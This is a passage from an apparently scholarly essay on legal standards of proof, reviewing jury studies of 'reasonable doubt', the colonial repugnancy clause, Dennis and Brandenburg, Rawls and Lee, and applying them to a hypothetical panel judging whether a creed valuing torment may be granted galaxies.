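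In *Davenport v. United States*, a federal trial judge refused to define "reasonable doubt" in a murder trial because he thought the federal courts prohibited it. In December 2025, Supreme Court Justice Sotomayor wrote that he was mistaken and that judges should decide case by case, for example by defining the phrase when the jury asks or when a lawyer has misstated the standard (Sotomayor, 2025). She agreed that the Court should not take the case, because the defence had filed late, and her statement does not overrule the Seventh Circuit.

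### What happens when the wording changes

Refusing to define the phrase does little harm if jurors take it to mean roughly what judges do. Horowitz and Kirkpatrick tested this in 1996 with the 480 jury-eligible adults mentioned earlier. They divided them into juries of six and gave each jury a simulated trial. In one version the evidence made guilt about 50% likely, and in the other about 85%. Each jury heard one of five wordings, all of which courts had found at least partly acceptable. Jurors then named the lowest probability of guilt at which they would convict, once before deliberating and once after. Contarino averaged the answers for each wording:

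| What the jurors heard | Average minimum for conviction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that leaves you "firmly convinced" | 75.9% | 10.3 |
| Proof that leaves you without a "real doubt" | 67.0% | 12.0 |
| "Beyond a reasonable doubt", with no definition | 59.3% | 9.5 |
| Proof about which you do not "waver or vacillate" | 58.1% | 8.6 |
| An "abiding conviction, to a moral certainty" | 57.7% | 7.7 |

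Even with the best of these wordings, jurors set a threshold about 14 points below that of judges, and two of the wordings did no better than leaving the phrase undefined. The standard deviations run from about 8 to 12 points for jurors, against 7 for judges in the most recent survey, which hardly supports Contarino's claim that the jurors' figures are far more varied. If these standard deviations describe individuals and not whole juries, the jurors differed from judges mainly in setting a lower threshold. The two wordings that raised the threshold also produced slightly more disagreement than the undefined phrase did.

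Other experiments also found that wording matters, but their results conflict on how. In a simulated rape trial by Kerr and colleagues (1976), as summarised by Dhami and colleagues, mock jurors demanded significantly more certainty when the instruction equated reasonable doubt with "any doubt" than when it said "substantial doubt" or gave no definition. Koch and Devine (1999) found that "firmly convinced" led to more guilty verdicts than no definition, the opposite of what Horowitz and Kirkpatrick's figures would predict. In a 2015 experiment by Cicchini and White, an instruction to search for the truth and not for doubt raised the conviction rate from 16% to 29%. No one who wrote such instructions for real trials can have intended all of these effects.

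Dhami and colleagues studied two instructions that fifteen states use between them. One describes proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in the most important affairs of life, and the other describes doubt that would make such a person hesitate. They recruited 200 people eligible for jury service at a British pharmaceutical company and gave 50 of them each wording. The other 100 read artificial mixtures of the two. Nobody read about an actual case. On average, the "willing to act" group put the standard at 89% and the "hesitate" group put it at 40%, which the researchers took as evidence that the second wording drastically lowers the standard.

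The comparison is unfair because the two groups answered different questions. The first said how much proof would make them willing to find someone guilty, and the second how much doubt would make them hesitate. A very strict juror might answer 95% to the first question and 5% to the second. Someone who hesitates at 40% doubt presumably convicts at anything above 60% certainty, which is lax but much stricter than convicting at 40%. The researchers' other measure, on which the averages were 95% and 79%, also asked one group about proof and the other about doubt. The low figure for the "hesitate" wording in Weinstein's small survey of jurors is probably better evidence against that wording, because everyone there answered the same question.

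The spread of the answers is more informative. The standard deviation was 8 points for "willing to act" and 28 for "hesitate". Part of the larger figure may come from people who turned the question about doubt into one about certainty, but an instruction that people can read in two opposite ways is also a poor one for a jury. In an earlier experiment by the same team, "sure", the English wording, produced more disagreement than either "firmly convinced" or no definition.

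Mock jurors have responded more reliably to changes in the standard of proof when it was stated as a number. Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) gave mock jurors in civil cases either the usual legal definitions of the three standards of proof or a probability of 51%, 71% or 91%. Verdicts did not differ reliably between the weakest and strongest legal definitions, although the legal difference between them is enormous. Jurors given percentages found for the plaintiff less often as the percentage rose. Kagehiro reached the same conclusion about numerical and verbal definitions more generally in a 1990 review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*. Dhami and colleagues consider the evidence on numbers mixed.

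The Kagehiro and Stanton result gives only limited support to numerical standards. It shows that jurors as a group demand more proof when given a higher number, which is the least that any standard should achieve. Jurors given the same number can still disagree about how likely the claim is, and so about the verdict. The legal definitions may not have failed because of vagueness alone, since jurors may take in very little of what a judge tells them. Reifman, Gusick and Ellsworth studied 558 people called for jury duty in Michigan and found, by Contarino's account, that fewer than a third of those who sat on criminal juries knew that the prosecution had the burden of proof. Those who asked the judge about the burden of proof understood it no better afterwards. The members of a panel on value systems could spend months learning their instructions, so some of the problems juries have with verbal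 standards might not arise there.

### Whether one person's threshold moves

There is less evidence that the same person changes the threshold from case to case, because most experiments give each person only one case. Conklin's students set a lower threshold for the man who assaulted an elderly woman than for the tired shop clerk, but different students read the two stories. His results suggest that people set lower thresholds for some cases, but do not show that any individual's threshold changed. Simon and Mahan's jurors wanted more certainty for murder than for petty larceny, but they were answering questions about crimes in general rather than returning verdicts. By contrast, Dhami found in 2008 that people's figures did not differ significantly whether or not they had a real manslaughter case to consider.

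Dhami's other method helps to explain how a person's threshold could move without their noticing. She and her colleagues gave people every percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of five and asked how well each one fitted the phrase. Most people accept a range, and in some earlier studies one person's range could run from around 50% to over 90%. Suppose a judge on the exclusion panel accepts anything from 80% to 95% as a fair reading of "beyond reasonable doubt". He is 85% sure that the torment creed fits the abhorrence criterion, and just as sure about a second creed whose adherents he happens to like. He could exclude the first by requiring 80%, admit the second by requiring 90%, and sincerely believe that he applied the same standard to both.

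This wouldn't happen in the same way with a threshold of 90%. He might still persuade himself that he was 91% sure about one creed and 89% sure about the other, but he would have to change his view of the evidence to do so.

### Saunders on equal treatment

Seltzer and colleagues assumed in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* that a standard of proof should mean the same thing across people, kinds of case and courtrooms. Harry Saunders, who had surveyed business people about the phrase "reasonable doubt", turned this into a constitutional argument in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2005). He argued that the state must give equal protection of its laws to people in the same position, such as two defendants who face the same charge on the same evidence. If jurors' thresholds differ as much as his survey suggests, one defendant may go to prison and the other go home only because they had different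 jurors. Saunders proposed giving every jury the same numerical threshold.

Of Simon's judges, 57% would convict on evidence that left them exactly 90% sure, which shows how large the effect could be. If one such judge decided each case alone, the verdict would be close to a coin toss. A panel of nine drawn at random from the same judges, voting by majority and without discussion, would convict about 66% of the time. If the nine had to be unanimous, they would convict less than 1% of the time, because at least one would nearly always vote to acquit. So a panel's voting rule can matter as much as its standard of proof, and a phrase like "beyond reasonable doubt" doesn't specify the judges' thresholds or how to combine their votes.

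Few people would accept a court that settled borderline cases by rolling fair dice, even though it would treat defendants equally in advance. Every defendant's equal chance of drawing a strict jury is therefore a weak objection to Saunders's number. A better objection is that the number would remove only one source of inequality, since two juries with the same 90% threshold may hear the same witness and come away 85% and 95% sure.

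The argument needs some adjusting for value systems. Saunders was concerned with thousands of defendants and thousands of juries, whereas a single panel might decide on every creed. Differences between the panel's members would then affect all the creeds alike, but the creeds would be treated unequally if the panel moved its threshold from one to the next. The evidence for such shifts is the thinnest of the three, but the torment creed would severely test anyone's ability to keep the threshold fixed.

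### Lilquist's defence of variation

In *Recasting Reasonable Doubt* (2002), the legal scholar Erik Lilquist argued that varying thresholds are a virtue, because how sure jurors ought to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do in the case before them. A wrongful conviction may lead to a fine for shoplifting or to execution for murder. A wrongful acquittal does little damage if the defendant is a shoplifter, but may lead to several deaths if the defendant is a serial killer. No single percentage suits all these cases, and a legislature can't foresee every one of them. A vague phrase lets jurors adjust the threshold to the facts they have heard.

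This is a good argument for thresholds that follow the stakes. But much of the variation researchers have measured does not seem to come from differences in stakes. McCauliff's judges had no case in front of them, so unless they were picturing different crimes, the stakes cannot explain why they disagreed. Nor can the stakes explain why Conklin's students demanded more certainty for Tom the clerk than for Lisa, if that gap was more than chance. Vague wording lets jurors take the gravity of a crime into account, but it also lets irrelevant details such as a name influence them.

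Lilquist's premise that the harm of a mistaken decision varies between cases holds for value systems. Mistakenly admitting the torment creed would fill some galaxies with beings in agony. Mistakenly admitting a creed that wanted to cover its galaxies with statues of its founder would waste those galaxies but hurt nobody. The harm of wrongful exclusion also varies, because a creed may have ten adherents or a billion. Requiring 95% confidence for every exclusion would probably set the standard too high for the torment creed and might set it too low for the statue-builders.

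Thresholds can vary with the stakes, as Lilquist wanted, without vague wording. Legislatures leave juries to adjust the threshold partly because they cannot set a separate one for every trial, but a body judging five creeds could set one for each. Before looking at the evidence, it might decide to exclude the torment creed at 80% and the statue-builders only at 99%, and publish these thresholds with its reasons.

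Having only a few cases also makes random variation more dangerous. Suppose that judges' thresholds scatter around the right level with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 10,000 trials, the average threshold would typically be about a tenth of a point off, so the system as a whole would strike roughly the right balance between the two kinds of mistake, though it would still wrong some individuals. Over five exclusion decisions, the average would typically be more than 4 points off, and any one of the five could easily be off by 10.

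Later panels could not correct the result either. A court can release a wrongly convicted prisoner, even if it can't give back the years. But the followers of a wrongly excluded creed would gain very little from winning an appeal after other groups had settled every galaxy, and no later ruling could undo the suffering caused by a wrongful inclusion. Because both mistakes are irreversible, irreversibility alone is no reason to set the threshold high or low, but it is a reason to know where the threshold is before acting on it.

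If judges set a separate threshold for each creed, they would know which creed they were dealing with and might choose the number that produced the verdict they wanted. They could try to prevent this by having somebody else set each threshold from a description of the stakes, without the creed's name or any of the evidence. For the torment creed, however, the description of the stakes would reveal which creed it was.

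## Verbal tests that have been used against doctrines and customs

Courts have had to decide whether the law should tolerate a whole custom or political doctrine. This is closer to deciding whether the torment creed should be allowed to control galaxies than a criminal trial is, because a trial is about something a person did. Judges in British colonies refused to enforce customs they found repugnant, and American judges worked out when a government could punish people for advocating revolution. The philosopher John Rawls set out conditions under which a tolerant society may restrict an intolerant group, and his test, like those of the courts, contained no numbers.

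### The repugnancy clause

In much of British Africa, legislation required the colonial courts to apply local customary law unless it was repugnant to "natural justice, equity and good conscience". Lawyers call this the repugnancy clause. The judges who applied it had usually trained in English law, and the final appeal was to the Privy Council in London.

Courts did not treat the clause's three apparent requirements separately. According to a Nigerian law report in the legal database vLex (2019), "equity" here means the same as "natural justice" and covers almost everything in "good conscience". The report cites an English textbook that equates equity, in its popular sense, with "natural justice or morality". So the clause gave judges little guidance beyond rejecting immoral customs.

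One of the clearest statements of how the test worked came from the Privy Council case *Eshugbayi Eleko v. The Officer Administering the Government of Nigeria* (1931). Eshugbayi was the head of the house of Docemo, whose earlier head had ceded Lagos to Queen Victoria in 1861. In August 1925 some members of the house met and declared him deposed. The acting governor approved the deposition and ordered him to leave within twenty-four hours, saying that local custom required a deposed chief to go. When he stayed, the government deported him, and he challenged his detention in court.

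The hearing raised the question of whether an older custom of killing deposed chiefs had softened into one of banishing them. Lord Atkin, who gave the judgment, accepted that barbarous customs can become milder, but only if the community recognises the milder version. He held that "the Court cannot itself transform a barbarous custom into a milder one", and that a custom still in its barbarous form "must be rejected as repugnant". He did not decide whether this custom was barbarous or whether it existed. The case went back to Nigeria because the courts there had wrongly thought they could not check everything the governor claimed.

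Under Atkin's rule, a panel could not invent and approve a milder version of a creed that values torment, such as one whose adherents only watch films about suffering. The panel could admit that version if the adherents had come to believe in it themselves. Harsanyi took nearly the opposite approach, excluding a sadist's cruel preferences and keeping the rest.

*Eleko* also shows how hard it can be to find out what a group's norms are. A week after the first meeting, 150 members of the house reportedly met to protest against the deposition. The government's lawyer argued that the governor's account should settle such questions, or very nearly settle them, but the Privy Council rejected this argument. The historian Martin Chanock argued in *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985) that much of the customary law of colonial Malawi and Zambia took shape under colonial rule, partly because chiefs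 and elders gave the courts accounts of custom that suited them. A panel that asked the torment creed's leaders what the creed required might hear a similarly convenient account.

Judges also disagreed about whose morality counted. In *Gwao bin Kilimo v. Kisunda bin Ifuti* (1938), a court in Tanganyika considered a custom that let a creditor take a father's cattle to satisfy a judgment against his son. The local version of the clause referred to "justice and morality", without specifying African or British morality. Judge Wilson ruled that a British court could apply only "its own British standard", since otherwise it might have to condone slavery, and he held the custom repugnant.

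The Privy Council was more accommodating in *Dawodu v. Danmole* (1962), where it upheld a Yoruba rule of inheritance. The rule divided a man's estate equally among the branches of the family descended from each of his wives, so an only child received more than a child with several full siblings. The Privy Council warned against readily assuming that natural justice requires the same thing where polygamy is generally accepted as where everybody is monogamous.

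Other cases came out as Wilson might have expected. In *Edet v. Essien* (1932), a Nigerian court rejected a man's claim to the children a woman had had with somebody else. He claimed them because he had never been repaid the bride price he had paid for her. A few decisions about different customs can't show how often judges were inconsistent. But Wilson and the Privy Council gave conflicting answers to a question the clause did not address, and a judge who followed either could claim to be applying the clause's words.

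Wilson had a point about slavery. If a panel judged each creed by its own community's standards, the torment creed would pass easily, because its adherents approve of it. The panel therefore needs an outside standard, but its members may then mistake what they are used to for what is right. A standard of proof might make them hesitate. Judges applying the clause heard evidence about whether a custom existed, but the clause did not say how sure they had to be that it was repugnant.

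### From "clear and present danger" to *Dennis*

American courts judged revolutionary doctrines by how dangerous it was to let people advocate them, not by whether they were immoral. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the defendants printed 15,000 copies of a pamphlet against conscription. Justice Holmes asked whether their words would "create a clear and present danger" of evils that Congress had a right to prevent, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It also upheld convictions over twelve newspaper articles and a single speech. Later that year it upheld convictions over two circulars, but Holmes dissented because he thought these defendants posed no such danger.

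Chief Justice Vinson reviewed this history in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dennis v. United States* (1951). He called the 1917 pamphlet an "insubstantial gesture" and remarked that the Court had nevertheless found a clear and present danger in it. He argued that the later dissents had not changed the principle, since the dissenters doubted only that such "puny efforts" would have an effect. If he was right, justices who agreed on the test reached opposite verdicts because they disagreed about how likely the harm was.

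Holmes's "clear and present danger" test is open to an objection even when judges get the probability right. Leslie Kendrick, in *On "Clear and Present Danger"*, pointed out that Holmes wanted ideas to compete for acceptance, yet his test allows the government to step in just when an idea starts to win people over. A panel that excluded creeds for being dangerous would likewise allow a creed endorsing torment while it had eleven followers and exclude it once it had persuaded half the population.

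In *Dennis*, after a nine-month trial, a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, the appeals court judge, Learned Hand, had to apply the "clear and present danger" test, but the government had presented no evidence of a present danger of revolution. He also discussed the lack of any fixed standard for how remote a danger could be and still count as "present".

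Hand restated the test as whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justified as much interference with free speech as was needed to avoid the danger. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, and Vinson, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, adopted Hand's formula. He thought it as succinct and inclusive as any other the Court might devise, and added, "More we cannot expect from words." He admitted that it was "not a neat, mathematical formulary" and that people could criticise any verbal standard as indefinite.

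Vinson's use of the formula was less mathematical than it sounds. Shortly before adopting it, he rejected "success or probability of success" as the criterion, because even a hopeless attempt at revolution would do great damage. So the evil might be a successful revolution, which was very unlikely, or an attempted one, which was more likely but less grave. Vinson gave no estimate for either. He cited the party's discipline, uprisings in other countries and poor relations with communist governments, and concluded that the danger was sufficient.

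In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dennis v. United States*, Justice Frankfurter agreed the convictions should stand, but he did not think a formula could resolve the conflict between free speech and national security. In a separate opinion, he warned against a "sonorous formula" that was only "a euphemistic disguise for an unresolved conflict".

The jurors at the trial had to be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the defendants had conspired to teach and advocate violent overthrow, and that they meant it to happen as soon as circumstances allowed. The defendants disputed this reading of Marxism, saying that their doctrine predicted violence only because the ruling classes would never allow a peaceful transition. The judge told the jurors that if they convicted, he would find the danger sufficient "as matter of law", and that this question was not theirs to decide. The U.S. Supreme Court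 approved this arrangement. The prosecution therefore had to prove the defendants' intent beyond reasonable doubt, but no stated standard of proof applied to the danger they posed.

### How a tiny probability can be enough

Ronald Steiner, in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, observed that under Hand's formula even a small probability can justify suppression if the supposed harm is grave enough. Suppose a judge rates the harm of suppressing a small party at 1 unit, counting the members' lost freedom and everyone else's lost chance to hear them. The judge should then suppress the party whenever the feared harm, multiplied by its probability, exceeds 1.

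| Feared harm, in units | Probability above which the judge suppresses the party |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

If the judge thinks that a revolution would do 10 million units of harm and that the party has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the expected harm is 10 units, or ten times the harm of suppressing the party. The judge must therefore suppress it, even though it would almost certainly not cause a revolution. If a million such parties came before the court, the formula would require it to suppress them all to prevent, on average, one revolution.

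Small errors in the probability estimate can also change the decision. If the feared harm is 100,000 units, a judge who puts its probability at one in 10,000 gets an expected harm of 10 and suppresses the party, while a judge who puts it at one in a million gets 0.1 and leaves the party alone. Nobody has enough experience of revolutions to say which judge is right.

The problem is worse for value systems, because people can easily imagine harms on the scale of galaxies. Suppose a peaceful creed's founding text includes an obscure line about cleansing through pain, and there is one chance in 100,000 that its adherents will someday take it as an instruction to create beings and torment them. If that would be a million times worse than wrongly excluding the creed, the expected harm of admitting it is again ten times the harm of wrongly excluding it, so the panel should exclude it. The same reasoning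 applies to most old religions, which have at least one similar line.

This depends on how much worse the feared harm can be than wrongful exclusion. If the panel compares a galaxy full of torment with the good galaxy the creed would otherwise have made, and uses MacAskill's tentative view that bad things weigh 4 to 10 times as much as good ones, it would exclude a creed only if the probability of torment were at least about 10 to 25%. Hand's formula sets no such limit, so a frightened judge can always offset a low probability by imagining a graver evil.

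Hand's formula permits only as much interference as is "necessary to avoid the danger", a restraint his critics rarely discuss. A panel worried about the obscure line could therefore give the creed's adherents their galaxies on condition that they sign an enforceable promise never to create suffering beings. Adherents with no such plans would lose almost nothing by signing. The promise would be useless with the torment creed proper, whose adherents want galaxies in order to create suffering beings.

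### *Brandenburg* and the case for a minimum probability

The Supreme Court replaced these tests in a much smaller case. In 1964 a Ku Klux Klan leader invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm, where twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, burned a cross. He said in a speech that if the government went on suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

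In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may not forbid people to advocate force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also "likely to incite or produce such action". Under this test, the severity of the feared harm cannot make up for a low probability that the lawless action will occur.

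The Court claimed that *Dennis* had rested on the same principle. Justice Douglas agreed with the result but thought that *Dennis* had distorted the "clear and present danger" test "beyond recognition". He wanted to abandon the test because judges had manipulated it so easily in the past. He described the threats in the old cases as "often loud but always puny", and blamed judges so attached to the status quo that critical analysis made them nervous.

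The law professor Jonathan Masur offered a more general defence of the Court's approach. Lower courts and scholars had assumed that judges should weigh the costs and benefits whenever free speech conflicts with national security. According to Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, the Supreme Court refused to do this and instead set a floor, meaning a minimum probability that a threat must reach before it counts at all. He argued that the floor corrects for two biases that would otherwise make courts overestimate threats:

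- The government, which wants to restrict the speech, has information that the court and the speaker lack.
- Judges, like other people, tend to overstate dangers that are very unlikely but emotionally vivid.

The second bias has some experimental support. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, cited experiments with electric shocks and arsenic as evidence that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people's concern hardly changes even if its probability changes a lot. A floor also has precedents outside free speech law. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, described such rules as widespread in American risk regulation, where officials must ask whether an outcome's probability is above or below a low threshold.

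Masur and Sunstein describe slightly different biases, and a probability floor corrects one better than the other. Suppose the floor is 5%. A judge who thinks a creed has a one-in-100,000 chance of turning to torture, but is too horrified to care about the odds, would have to allow the creed. A judge whose horror leads him to sincerely put the chance at 10% could exclude it, even if the true figure is one in 100,000. The floor would have to be well above most frightened overestimates to protect the creed from him. *Brandenburg*'s word "likely" probably sets a floor that high, if it means anything close to "more likely than not".

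Masur's first reason applies less easily to value systems. In a security case, the government may have secret intelligence about the defendant. When a panel judges a creed, its adherents have the best information about what they want, and they would like to be included. Rival groups, however, could receive a larger share of the galaxies if the panel excluded the creed, so they would have a motive to supply alarming evidence.

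A floor can also force a panel to ignore serious risks. If a creed has a 3% chance of creating suffering beings, and doing so would be a thousand times worse than wrongly excluding the creed, the expected harm of allowing it is thirty times the harm of wrongful exclusion. A panel with a 5% floor would have to ignore that risk. Masur argues that courts are so prone to exaggerate small risks that ignoring them does less damage overall. Whether this holds for people judging value systems depends on how badly they exaggerate, which no one has studied.

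People tend to demand exceptions again whenever they are afraid. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some scholars wanted to relax the *Brandenburg* test because of the "catastrophic danger" of terrorism. *Terrorism and Brandenburg* (2019) compares this argument with those made in earlier crises and finds them very similar. Healy (2009) thought that the test had always lacked adequate foundations, because nobody had satisfactorily explained why the law should protect advocacy of crime or how much protection it should get. He argued that such advocacy deserves protection because it serves the search for truth, self-government and self-fulfilment.

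A panel could adopt *Brandenburg*'s requirement of likelihood but not its requirement of imminence. If the panel met before anyone had settled other galaxies, the torment creed's plans might be thousands of years from completion. By the time the suffering was imminent, the adherents might be millions of light years away and impossible to stop.

### Rawls on tolerating the intolerant

Rawls argued in sections 34 and 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the state may limit the freedom of conscience of religious and moral groups within one society only to protect public order, on which everyone's liberty depends. He required that the damage to public order be "reasonably certain or imminent", not just possible or, in certain cases, even probable.

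Rawls also required the state to show this through ordinary observation and ways of reasoning that everybody can accept, including scientific methods where they are uncontroversial. He used the condition to separate two kinds of intolerance. Thomas Aquinas defended the death penalty for heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith is worse than counterfeiting money, since faith is the life of the soul. Rawls objected that this premise is a matter of dogma, so no evidence could settle it for people who do not share the faith. Locke and Rousseau would not tolerate certain groups, such as atheists, because they thought these groups could not be trusted to keep the bonds of society. Rawls thought Locke and Rousseau were wrong too, but that more historical experience could have corrected them.

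A panel applying this condition could exclude the torment creed for what its adherents would do, given ordinary evidence of their plans, but not because a sacred text called it evil. The condition does not fully settle whether suffering is bad enough to justify exclusion, since people do not learn that by observation. But nearly everybody, including the adherents, could agree on what suffering is and whether the new beings would suffer.

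In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls considers what a tolerant society may do about an intolerant sect. He argued that the sect has no right to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, because people can complain only about violations of principles that they accept themselves. Arbital's proposal for extrapolating everybody's wishes uses much the same reasoning against people who would act without concern for others. But Rawls did not think that lacking a right to complain was enough to justify suppressing the sect. The tolerant may restrict it only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and that of free institutions are in danger.

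The wording of section 35 is weaker than that of section 34. Someone may reasonably believe that he is in danger when there is a 10% chance of harm, for example if he learns that one of the ten drinks on a tray is poisoned. Harm that is "reasonably certain", as section 34 requires, must surely be much more probable than that. Rawls may have meant both passages to express the same standard, but a judge could quote section 35 to restrict a sect or section 34 to leave it alone. Rawls was less ambiguous when he later discussed the American cases on advocating revolution. He held that a government may restrict political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when democratic institutions can no longer work effectively.

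Rawls could set the bar this high because he expected most intolerant groups to become less intolerant, since people who benefit from just institutions tend to become loyal to them over time. A sect would keep its intolerance only if it were strong enough to impose its will at once, or grew too quickly for this loyalty to develop. That expectation may be reasonable for a sect whose members go to the same schools and courts as everyone else, but not for adherents who leave to govern galaxies of their own, because they would no longer live under those institutions. For the torment creed, Rawls's argument supports a long period of living together before anybody divides up the galaxies.

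Rawls's test also fits this harm poorly. The torment creed's adherents might pay their taxes, respect their neighbours' freedom and pose no threat to public order. Their victims would be beings who did not exist yet. Under Rawls's conditions, the panel could exclude the creed only if it decided that such beings were also entitled to equal liberty, which is a moral judgment that cannot be derived from his standard of likelihood.

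### What each test left to the judge

| Test | What had to be wrong with the custom, doctrine or group | How likely or certain this had to be | What the judge had to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repugnancy clause | It was contrary to "natural justice, equity and good conscience" | Not stated | Whose morality to use, and how bad was too bad |
| "Clear and present danger" | Advocating it threatened an evil that Congress could prevent | "Clear" | How probable and how soon the evil had to be |
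| *Dennis* | The same | Any probability, if the evil was grave enough | How grave, how probable, and how much free speech it was worth |
| *Brandenburg* | Its advocates aimed at imminent lawless action | "Likely" | What counted as "likely" and "imminent" |
| Rawls | It endangered public order or equal liberty | "Reasonably certain or imminent" in section 34 | How certain was reasonably certain, and which beings' liberty counted |

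A stated probability would have been most useful in the second and fourth rows, where the courts had specified the type of harm and mainly had to decide how likely it was. In *Brandenburg*, 60% could replace "likely" without changing the rest of the test. A number would have helped little with the repugnancy clause. If Wilson had needed to be 95% sure that the cattle custom was repugnant by British standards, he would still have been applying those standards and would probably have reached the same decision.

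*Dennis* needed numbers more than any of the others, because its formula requires judges to discount one quantity by another, and they never said what either quantity was. But figures would have helped little unless the judges had also justified them. Hand could have reached the same verdict by writing that a revolution had a 1% chance and would do a thousand times more harm than imprisoning eleven people, though critics would at least have known which figure to attack.

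The jury instructions in *Dennis* also show that a demanding phrase can apply to only part of a decision. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" covered the conspiracy and the defendants' intentions, but it did not require the judge to be any more certain that the defendants were dangerous. A rule that excluded creeds only if they were "abhorrent beyond reasonable doubt" could work in the same way. The panel might use the torment creed's texts to establish, to the strictest standard, what its adherents want, and then decide with much less care whether that is bad enough to exclude them.

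## Whether abhorrence can have a probability

A panel judging the torment creed would face a mixture of questions, as the *Dennis* court did. Before it could call the creed abhorrent, it would have to settle at least four claims:

- The adherents want some beings to suffer for its own sake, and do not just see suffering as a penance that helps the sufferer.
- Given galaxies, they would act on that wish, possibly thousands of years from now.
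- The beings they created would really suffer.
- Doing this is bad enough for the panel to deny them any share.

The claims about the adherents' wishes, their plans and the beings' suffering are factual. Evidence bears on each of them, though they may be very hard to establish, especially if the beings are unlike any that exist today. The last claim is moral, so documents and witnesses could not settle it.

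If all four claims can have probabilities, a judge can multiply them. Suppose she is 95% sure of what the adherents want, 92% sure that they would act on it if they want it, 98% sure that the beings would then suffer, and 97% sure that all this would be bad enough. She is then about 83% sure of the whole verdict. She would exclude the creed if the rule required 90% certainty of each claim, but not if it required 90% certainty of the verdict, so a numerical standard has to specify which it requires. It also has to assume that her 97% measures something, which many American judges would deny.

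### Lee on moral words in criminal law

Statutes define many crimes partly in moral words. In New York, one kind of murder requires "depraved indifference to human life", and elsewhere prosecutors must show that conduct was cruel, reckless or unjustifiable. Lee (2016), in *Reasonable Doubt and Moral Elements*, argued that jurors should not have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that such words apply.

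Lee began with a steak. Someone who thinks it is medium rare may be unsure because the room is dark, which is a doubt about facts. In perfect light she may still be unsure because the steak is close to the border with rare. Lee called this a doubt about norms, meaning a doubt about how an evaluative word applies. Jurors can have either kind of doubt about a crime, and the argument runs as follows:

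1. American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime (each part of its definition) beyond reasonable doubt.
2. Some elements are moral words, such as "cruel".
3. Reasonable people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a moral word applies.
4. Courts commonly tell jurors to acquit if there is a real possibility of innocence, or if the evidence reasonably permits either conclusion.
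5. So a juror who believes that an act was cruel must still acquit if she sees that a reasonable person could disagree.
6. "Cruel" then covers only what every reasonable person would call cruel.
7. This defeats the purposes for which legislatures use such words, so the standard should not apply to them.

The opening premise rests on *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a case about false statements to a federal housing department. The government had argued that different standards of proof do not suit questions of law. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a jury must both find the facts and apply the legal test to them.

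Lee used real cases to support the premise about reasonable disagreement. During a quarrel in Michigan, a mother dropped her eight-month-old baby about four feet onto a pavement, apparently without injuring her. The jury convicted the mother under a statute that defined "cruel" as "brutal, inhuman, sadistic, or that which torments". Jurors could have agreed on exactly how the baby fell and still disagreed about whether the act was cruel, because "cruel" has no sharp boundary. In Louisiana, a father whipped his son with a belt over his behaviour at school. Whether the boy's pain was "unjustifiable" depends partly on one's view of corporal punishment, so measuring the pain more exactly would not settle the question. In New Jersey, a man allegedly stood naked at his window as schoolgirls walked past, and prosecutors charged him with sexual conduct that would "impair or debauch the morals" of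 a child. Someone could think his behaviour plainly wrong and still doubt that those words describe it.

The word "abhorrent" raises the same difficulties. A panel might be unsure how bad a value system must be to count as abhorrent, disagree about whether punishment for its own sake is bad at all, or decide that covering galaxies with statues is an appalling waste but that "abhorrent" is the wrong word for it.

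A scale can illustrate the narrowing in step 6. Suppose acts run from 0 to 100 in cruelty, and the points where reasonable people think "cruel" begins are spread evenly between 40 and 80. A juror who draws the line at 50 has no doubt that the act before her is a 70, but she must acquit because a reasonable person could draw the line at 75. In effect, "cruel" now begins at 80.

According to Lee, legislatures have three reasons for choosing open-ended words. They cannot foresee every way of being reckless or cruel, so an exact list would contain mistakes. An ordinary moral word may also guide people better than a technical one, since it warns them away from borderline conduct. And the legislature may want judges and juries to make some of the moral decisions, because they will know the particular case. Lee thought it odd to give jurors a decision because of their moral sense and then forbid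 them to act on that sense whenever somebody might reasonably disagree. Legislators themselves face no standard of proof when they decide to ban cruelty.

One possible reply is that doubt should favour the accused, whatever its source. Under the rule of lenity, courts already read unclear criminal statutes narrowly, partly because people deserve fair warning. Lee answered that the usual case for leniency concerns the factually innocent. Many people accept that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to convict one innocent person, but it is less obvious that it is better to let ten people who were slightly cruel go free than to convict one who was almost cruel. Lee conceded that somebody could hold that view, but thought it needed its own defence.

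That defence is easier to give for value systems. If the panel wrongly judged an almost abhorrent creed to be abhorrent, the creed would lose its galaxies permanently. Lee also relied on the idea that people who come close to cruelty know they are taking a risk, which is hardly fair to say of someone's deepest convictions. A panel might therefore want "abhorrent" to cover only the extreme cases. Its drafters could achieve this more openly with a narrower criterion, such as "would create beings in order to make them suffer".

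Lee's argument does not show that moral claims lack probabilities. It depends on jurors having real doubts about moral words, and it is an objection to a very high standard. Suppose reasonable people's thresholds for calling an act cruel are spread evenly from 40 to 80. A juror who requires that more than half of them would call the act cruel convicts at anything above 60, and one who requires 95% convicts above 78. These percentages have a clear meaning, but they measure agreement among reasonable people, and an act could be wrong even if most people saw nothing wrong with it.

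### Mercy in *Kansas v. Carr*

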